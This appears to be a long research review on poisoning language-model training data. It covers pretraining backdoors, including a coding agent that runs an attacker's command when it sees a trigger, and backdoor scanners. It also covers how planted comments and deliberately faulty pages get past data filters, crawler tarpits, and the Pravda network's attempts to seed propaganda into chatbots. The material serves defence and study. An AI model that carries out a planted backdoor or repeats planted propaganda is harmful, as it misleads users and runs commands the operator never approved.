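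The effect of greater dilution is harder to judge. About one in 620,000 training tokens was poisoned for Souly's largest model. Reflection's Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the same 250 documents would make up one token in 57 million, a share about 90 times smaller. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will continue as models grow.

It is also unclear which behaviours an attacker can plant with so few documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and even Hu's more dangerous backdoor repeats a fixed command. A backdoored coding agent could do subtler harm by adding a different security flaw to each program it edits. Hu's team did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can teach an agent to do that.

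Both teams put the poison into the training set themselves. A real attacker would first have to get it past the developer's filters, and Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than writing enough documents. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee one web page's inclusion in the training set could make that page longer.

### What later clean training removes

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training, so they could not say whether those backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot. They did test other backdoors against further training on clean data. Pythia's German backdoor weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. Llama's backdoor almost disappeared when fine-tuning began with the poisoned examples and continued with 100,000 clean ones.

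The backdoor weakened faster when the team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples teach the opposite of what the backdoor does. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose examples so well, although normal safety training does teach models to refuse many harmful requests.

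In Hu's experiment, clean post-training made the backdoor visible instead of removing it. Right after pretraining, the largest model issued the attacker's command for 30.2% of requests containing the ordinary string, where a request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The figure rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and was 92.7% after the last. The model had not learned the format of a conversation when pretraining ended. Post-training taught it to answer requests with commands, but nothing in the clean examples contradicted what it had learned about the trigger.

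Other studies also give mixed results on whether later training removes backdoors. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that made models obey harmful requests mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors they had deliberately added by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. For agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four outcomes of later fine-tuning: the backdoor disappears, partly survives, persists or takes a different route. Developers therefore cannot assume that ordinary training will remove backdoors, and need ways to look for them directly.

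### Finding and removing backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that detects backdoors without prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out phrases that keep recurring. It then tries pieces of these phrases as triggers and checks whether the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether its answer differs sharply from the usual one. An approximate match to the real trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

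The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because the clean sample was small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. It also works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that attackers plant backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining, where the poison is a far smaller part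 of the training data.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with two backdoored models built by other researchers. The method found prompts similar to each trigger, which could guide an investigator's search, but none of them set off the backdoor.

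A small amount of poison can also be harder to detect. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for models in which someone has poisoned one task. When the auditors knew which task to check, they detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. When they also had to find the task, they got 53 to 56 right. At the smallest of three poison budgets, they detected only 11 or 12 of 36 models even when they knew the task, compared with 21 to 23 at the largest. They did better with strong backdoors, detecting 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time.

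*From Poisoned to Aware* describes training that teaches a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, which the developer can then use to remove the backdoor. Other methods edit the model's internal numbers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports one for two models with about 4 billion parameters each. After the edit, the models' internal activity looked the same with and without the trigger, and the part associated with refusing harmful requests remained.

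For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before the computer runs them. The operator can keep the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures do not depend on finding the trigger and could stop an unexpected download even if the request looks normal. They would be less effective against an agent that writes code with a hidden flaw, since writing code is what the user asked it to do.

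## Planted comments and deliberately faulty pages: what passes the data filters

Planted text can affect a model's training only if it gets past the developer's filters. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how well such filters keep it out. One estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a training set. The other studied pages that opponents of AI had deliberately filled with nonsense or errors.

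### The chance that a comment reaches a training set

An attacker who posts comments does not need to buy a domain or time an edit to Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker with no more access than an ordinary visitor, who uses software to post on many sites and does not know which pages a developer will use. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page succeeds as

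*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives extraction) × *P*(page survives filtering).

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites to avoid harming them. They then processed the pages with the tools behind Olmo 3's training data. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

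The pages then went through three filters. Rules against spam and badly formed text let 28.8% through, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. The overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 0.15%.

An attacker who wants *n* documents in the training set must try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the chance that any one page gets in. In Souly's experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. With *p* at 0.0013, getting that many into the training set would take roughly 190,000 pages.

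Most of those attempts would be wasted on pages without comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 6,300 of them (250/(0.719 × 0.055)). However, the estimate assumes that anyone can post wherever comments appear. Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some comments, and stored pages don't show how many.

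The figure of 250 documents is doubtful here because comments are short. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set to match Souly's 420,000 tokens, and would have to try more than six million pages to get them there.

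Graf and colleagues had an AI model revise planted comments repeatedly, using feedback on which ones had survived the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment has little influence on the score. One page passed the quality filter with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

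Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they proved ineffective for planting text in Common Crawl. Advertising networks usually fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running their code. Graf and colleagues found that of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 93% were empty and none contained a text advertisement.

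They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but usually inside a separate frame whose text the page's own code could not read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, with nothing from advertisers.

Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase about 300 poisoned pages of each of four kinds. Gibberish answers survived on 1.2% of pages, and answers that merely repeated the question on 1.0%. In poison meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the harmful answer survived on 70% of pages but the trigger on only 6.7%.

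Rewriting would therefore probably have ruined the gibberish backdoor that Souly's team planted. It was much less effective against false or biased claims in ordinary English, 65.3% of which survived. Paraphrasing a page does not require a model to remove a false claim that is clearly written.

### A planted preference that faded as models grew

Graf and colleagues also trained models to see whether planted comments would change their answers. The comments favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After training, they gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded which the model rated as more probable. Unpoisoned models chose the attacker's favourite slightly more than half the time.

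The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate before and after instruction tuning on clean data. Instruction tuning is the stage of post-training in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
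| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In these tests, the comments were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the labels to make the text look more natural, the effect on the two largest models after tuning was close to zero.

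Hu's agent backdoor, by contrast, grew stronger with model size and survived post-training. Neither the way the two teams measured success nor the amount of poison explains the difference. Allowing 32 attempts at each request raised Hu's figures, but the single-attempt success rate also rose with model size. Graf's largest model trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, while Hu's models all trained on the same amount.

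The type of behaviour probably matters more. A preference for Boeing affects every comparison with Airbus, and many ordinary web pages describe the two companies differently. Tuning on clean conversations may also make the model's answers more balanced. Hu's backdoor activates only when its trigger is present, so ordinary training examples do little to contradict it.

The style of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues tried sample conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the attacker's command. They also tried ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a software update, that state the connection between trigger and command as a fact, and these were more effective. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but not a false belief.

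Graf's comments were questions with answers, so they resemble the weaker style. They were also more repetitive than Hu's documents, which covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Each of Graf's experiments used only 40 question-and-answer pairs, and at the higher dose the largest model must have been trained on each pair roughly 26,000 times. But style cannot be the whole explanation, because Hu's sample conversations also worked better on larger models.

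The two results may not conflict. Most of the decline in Graf's experiment happened between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and Hu's smallest model had 600 million. Graf's figures rose slightly from 709 million to 1.3 billion parameters. To settle the question, someone would have to put both kinds of poison into the same models.

### Why website owners set traps for crawlers

Some website operators want crawlers to collect bad data. They complain that AI companies take their work without permission and overload their servers. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reported that Anthropic's crawler had visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day.

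Website owners can use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 40 days of traffic to 36 websites at Duke University. On one busy site, they tried three increasingly strict versions of the file and found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

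Most owners who object block the crawler. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching program. About 21% of the sites refused but served the same page to an ordinary browser. Some were probably guarding against impostors. When the team tried some of the refused pages through a genuine AI company's program, which sites could verify by its internet address, it received 77% of them. The team found few pages written only for AI systems.

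A crawler tarpit is a more aggressive response that gives the crawler an endless supply of computer-generated pages, each linking to more. Nepenthes, a tarpit that a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025, loads its pages very slowly and writes them with a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The sentences look normal at a glance but make no sense. Iocaine, a similar tool, sits in front of a real website and sends unwanted crawlers pages of titles and links with no article.

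These mazes waste a crawler's time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a test crawler on a copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. OpenAI told Ars Technica (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*) that it designs its systems to withstand such efforts.

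Poison Fountain, which appeared around the start of 2026, aims to damage the models themselves. A website owner sets up a server to pass crawlers' requests to the service, which replies with newly generated code or text. This material looks like ordinary programs and technical documentation but contains deliberate errors. The organisers are motivated mainly by their view that AI is a threat to humanity, rather than by copyright or server costs. They say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

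### Faulty code that passed as real code

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 for false facts, broken logic, and calls to software functions that do not exist or do not work as written. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

The researchers then ran all the code samples through the filters of StarCoder2, a public recipe for preparing code as training data. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the software-sharing site GitHub. They removed faulty and sound samples at nearly the same rate, so 65.2% of the checked code that passed was still defective.

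Real code has bugs too, and the team did not have people check the GitHub files in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than real code. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories rather than web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the faulty code to one. Another tool, Slopinator, already does this automatically.

Results for text varied much more. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived three public recipes for cleaning web pages.

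| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text appears to pass the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages do, partly because all three recipes keep only English and most crawled pages are in other languages. Among crawled pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%.

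A single formatting rule caused 97% of the removals of Poison Fountain's faulty text, and it removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate, so the filters were not removing the text for its errors. DCLM's quality classifier, applied on its own, rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

Formatting also determined whether some tarpit pages passed the filters. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a blogger's home-made tarpit to change one feature of its pages at a time. One trivial formatting change raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions. DCLM rejected every page in both versions, but it also rejects nearly all genuine web pages.

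Graf's team and Zhang's team worked with very different material, but both found that the filters selected pages by how they were written and laid out, and hardly at all by whether they were true. Rules designed to remove spam and menus offer little protection against someone who writes false statements in good English.

### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

Some of this material is already in public collections. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 for web addresses where Reddit users had said such tools were running. They found 564 distinct documents, of which Nepenthes had produced 495, the blogger's tarpit 55 and Poison Fountain 14. All came from sites that the tools' own developers ran.

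The total is an undercount, since it excludes 4,353 documents in the archive from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The team left them out because the Reddit posts it studied didn't mention those addresses. Even with these documents included, the material is a tiny part of the archive, which adds about two billion pages with each snapshot.

A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters, so Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, the filtered collection that Hu's team used to train its agents. They scanned more than 443 million documents from two 2025 snapshots and found one of the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in those snapshots. That is about the number expected from their tests, in which 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters.

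None of this shows that the tools have harmed a model, and the team did not train one on the tools' output. Poison Fountain is also badly suited to planting a backdoor, which requires training a model on the same trigger and response many times. The service generates something new for every request, and each of the errors that the three people confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 responses, so a model would be unlikely to learn any particular error. A general loss of quality is more likely, but that depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, so far more websites would have to take part.

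### Who bears the damage

Tarpits and poisoning services can harm people who have done nothing to the website owner. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If Poison Fountain worked as intended, a programmer or a hospital using an AI coding assistant might receive faulty software without knowing why.

The traps also catch crawlers that follow the rules. The public Nepenthes maze that Zhang and colleagues examined did not use robots.txt to warn crawlers away, so even crawlers that obey the file could enter it. Poison Fountain's own site returned generated text even when a crawler requested robots.txt. An owner could avoid this by listing the trap as off limits in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file would enter it.

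Public collections are especially exposed. A large company can crawl the web itself and pay for better checks, whereas a university group may have to rely on Common Crawl or FineWeb, the only places where anyone has so far confirmed finding the poisoned material. Website owners can reply that blocking has failed them and that a company can avoid the poison by respecting their wishes. This is a fair defence of a trap that only disobedient crawlers enter, but it does not justify damaging a shared archive.

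### Nightshade and protected images

Artists have a similar tool called Nightshade. It changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator during training. If enough altered pictures carry the caption "dog", the model may learn to draw something else when a user asks for a dog. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted a model's response to a chosen prompt. A related tool, Glaze, tries to stop models from imitating an artist's style.

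Nightshade's designers wanted to give companies a reason to respect artists' requests not to use their work. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that the tool would help even if developers learned to detect the altered pictures, because they would then leave them out of training, as the artists wished.

Later research has weakened that argument. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that finds and removes the alterations, so developers can train on the pictures instead of leaving them out. The method detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio, where some of the team worked.

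Glaze has a similar weakness. Its alterations follow patterns that recur across pictures, which helps software recognise and remove them (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025).

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that removing several kinds of image protection no longer requires a specialised tool, because ordinary AI image editors can do it without special adaptation. The paper also points out that once a protected picture is online, anyone can keep a copy and wait for a better removal method, and the artist cannot strengthen the protection on that copy.

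### Checking sources as well as style

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments from web pages before training or check their quality separately. They also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page, since a new comment deserves more suspicion than the article above it. Removing all comments would be simplest, but developers could lose useful material, such as the forum explanations that Olmo's quality classifier favours.

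Website operators can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and looking for repeated comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so safer default settings in WordPress could protect many sites.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers watch online communities for the addresses of tarpits and Poison Fountain and block them. This would have caught all 564 documents in their main count, but not the much larger number from Iocaine's developer. Searching for known poisoned passages would not help much against Poison Fountain, because it rarely repeats a response.

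Checking the content itself is harder. Software can test whether the components a program tries to load exist, but Poison Fountain's code did better on this test than genuine code from a public collection. Zhang and colleagues also asked six AI models to look for the defects that people had found. The best model agreed with the people on 80% of the samples, not much better than the 68% it would have scored by calling every sample defective. These were small or older models, and stronger ones may do better, especially if they can run the code.

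Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies should treat data as manufacturers treat parts from suppliers, checking more closely where it comes from and testing the finished product more. Hu and colleagues also recommend giving more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web text. They warn that filters would have to catch almost every poisoned document, because a small number may be enough to poison a model.

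## The Pravda network: propaganda in web archives and chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages. Hardly anyone seems to read them. The US non-profit American Sunlight Project, in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), suggested that the operators may be publishing for AI systems instead, a tactic known as LLM (large language model) grooming.

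The network's articles could reach a chatbot through training or retrieval. Researchers have repeatedly seen chatbots retrieve and cite Pravda pages. There is much less evidence about training, because most of the articles are newer than the models that outsiders can examine closely.

### A network with few readers

The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Software fills the network's sites entirely with items copied and translated from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The sites target particular countries, languages or subjects, such as NATO or the French president.

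The often quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which counted what ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 articles each, and scaled this up. More than half of the articles counted came from a single Serbian-language site, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The true figure may well be higher, although many of the articles are translations of one another.

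One of the Pravda network's English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The Pravda sites also lack a search function and scroll badly, which suggests that their operators care little about human visitors.

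This makes LLM grooming plausible but does not prove it. The American Sunlight Project itself listed two other possible motives, which were to saturate the internet with pro-Russian content or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". So at least one propagandist had the idea, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the Pravda network.

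### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. For example, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social.

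The 33.6% figure does not measure how much misinformation came from Pravda. About 151 responses repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to false stories on Pravda sites, so at least 95 repeated a claim without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the gap. Other chatbots may have found the same claims in the Russian media that Pravda copies.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less misinformation. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 English prompts, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda page to support a false claim.

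The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure claims and wording meant to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as doubtful together with answers that endorsed it. NewsGuard's scoring rules partly support the last point, because an answer that repeated a false claim counted as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution. A third of the prompts were also deliberately written to elicit misinformation, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

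### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations mainly to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. Suppose a Pravda site publishes a detailed story about a secret laboratory, and no reputable outlet mentions it. A chatbot that searches for the laboratory will find the Pravda story because there is little else to find. The network doesn't need millions of articles for this to happen.

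The pattern of citations fits this explanation. Three of the 13 prompts dealt with well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the other ten prompts, which dealt with more obscure claims.

But three well-known claims are a weak basis for a general rule. The team tested four chatbots in one language on one day, and repeating a prompt usually gave the same result, so the 416 responses contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would.

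Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because someone who invents a story is the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit data voids, but doubt that Pravda does so on purpose, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. Their argument about the operators' intentions is reasonable, but the chatbot's user gets the same false answer whether or not the operators meant to exploit a void.

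### Larger audits of newer chatbots

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December 2026, Greene and Shapiro describe a much larger study. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. The answers agreed with propaganda narratives less than 10% of the time, even when the questions were about those narratives. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

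*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. The assistants cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so the figures measure exposure to state sources rather than to false claims.

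Data voids cannot explain why the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The assistants' choice of sources in Russian seems to matter more. The think tank ISD found much smaller differences between Western European languages in its own audit. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 for French and German.

Chatbots still perform worst on data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large using only claims of this kind. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that went on to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

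The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots responded to claims from another Russian operation, a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6% of responses treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the sample at about 3,000 responses. OpenAI objected that the model Demos used had been available only to developers and has since been retired.

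| Audit | What the questions covered | Responses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 33.6% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from a fake human rights group | About 3,000 | 16.6% treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it |
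| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% to 71% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | 4.0% to 34.6% cited hostile-state sources, depending on language |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with propaganda narratives |

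The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation in results. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to how chatbots answer questions about Ukraine in general, but chatbots can do badly on obscure topics without much effect on an average over thousands of questions.

Large audits also depend on software to judge the answers. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could tell whether a web page supported a propaganda narrative. Human coders agreed with 73% of the most accurate model's "supportive" labels, and the model missed 31% of the pages that the coders considered supportive. Chatbot answers may be easier to judge, but small differences between automated audits should be treated with caution.

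### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides the main evidence on training data. Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easier to collect, though ordinary websites do this too.

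Even if all 40,000 articles were in the same crawl of about two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. The real share is probably smaller, since the articles accumulated over many months, but the count covers only the English-language site. The network can also enter training sets through Wikipedia, where some articles cite Pravda pages, as DFRLab reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025).

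The lab then looked for propaganda in a trained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

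This was an RT article, and the test could not show whether models have learned from Pravda. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its output. Reproducing an article also shows only that the model memorised the text. A model can complete a propaganda article from its first sentence and still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it.

Other operations had less success. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising them.

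Many sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, use code to load their articles. Common Crawl does not run this code, so the archived pages that the lab checked contained no article text. Common Crawl did capture the text of press releases on Glassbridge sites, and Llama reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

### Whether so little text can change a model's views

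DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew future models' answers, and cites the 250-document experiment. The comparison is misleading, even though the archive holds 160 times that many Pravda articles. The backdoor in the experiment depended on a rare trigger phrase, whereas a model trained on Pravda's claims about Ukraine would also be trained on a vast amount of other writing about the war.

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted are a closer comparison to propaganda. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the training text, its effect on the two largest models had mostly faded after tuning. Even those models were small, so the result is only a rough guide to propaganda's effect.

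Large amounts of state media in training data can change a model's political answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training set, or 1.64% of its Chinese text, matched material from state-coordinated media. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that state-coordinated news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia in a typical training set drawn from Common Crawl.

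The same team further trained Meta's Llama 2 on news scripted by the Chinese state. The model answered a question in Chinese by calling China autocratic beforehand and democratic after training on 64,000 documents, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

That experiment is better evidence about beliefs than the 250-document study because it did not use a trigger. But further training on a concentrated set of documents exposes a model to them much more intensively than training on a web crawl with the same documents scattered through it. The Chinese material's share of the Chinese text in the training set was also about 800 times the English Pravda articles' maximum share of a crawl. Pravda articles could matter more on narrow subjects, where they might make up much of the training data. Researchers could test this by training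 otherwise identical models with and without the Pravda pages.

### Blocking sources

Developers can stop a chatbot from retrieving a website without retraining the model. NewsGuard compares blocking the network's sites to whack-a-mole, because the network keeps adding domains and its claims remain available from the media it copies.

GDI tested Claude with and without a block on 191 sites. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 without the block and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but blocking the sites clearly did not stop Claude from agreeing with the claims.

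Tonneau and colleagues measured the same weakness in ordinary search engines. They collected search results in nine languages in January 2024 and had trained coders judge whether each of 2,183 pages supported one of 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. A list of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of the supportive pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged were not supportive. Of the supportive pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites.

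One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were backfiring on Europe. The Kremlin promotes this view, but Europeans can hold it for their own reasons. A filter strict enough to catch every such page would also remove legitimate political argument.

The EU restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to their content, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

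### Filtering archives before training

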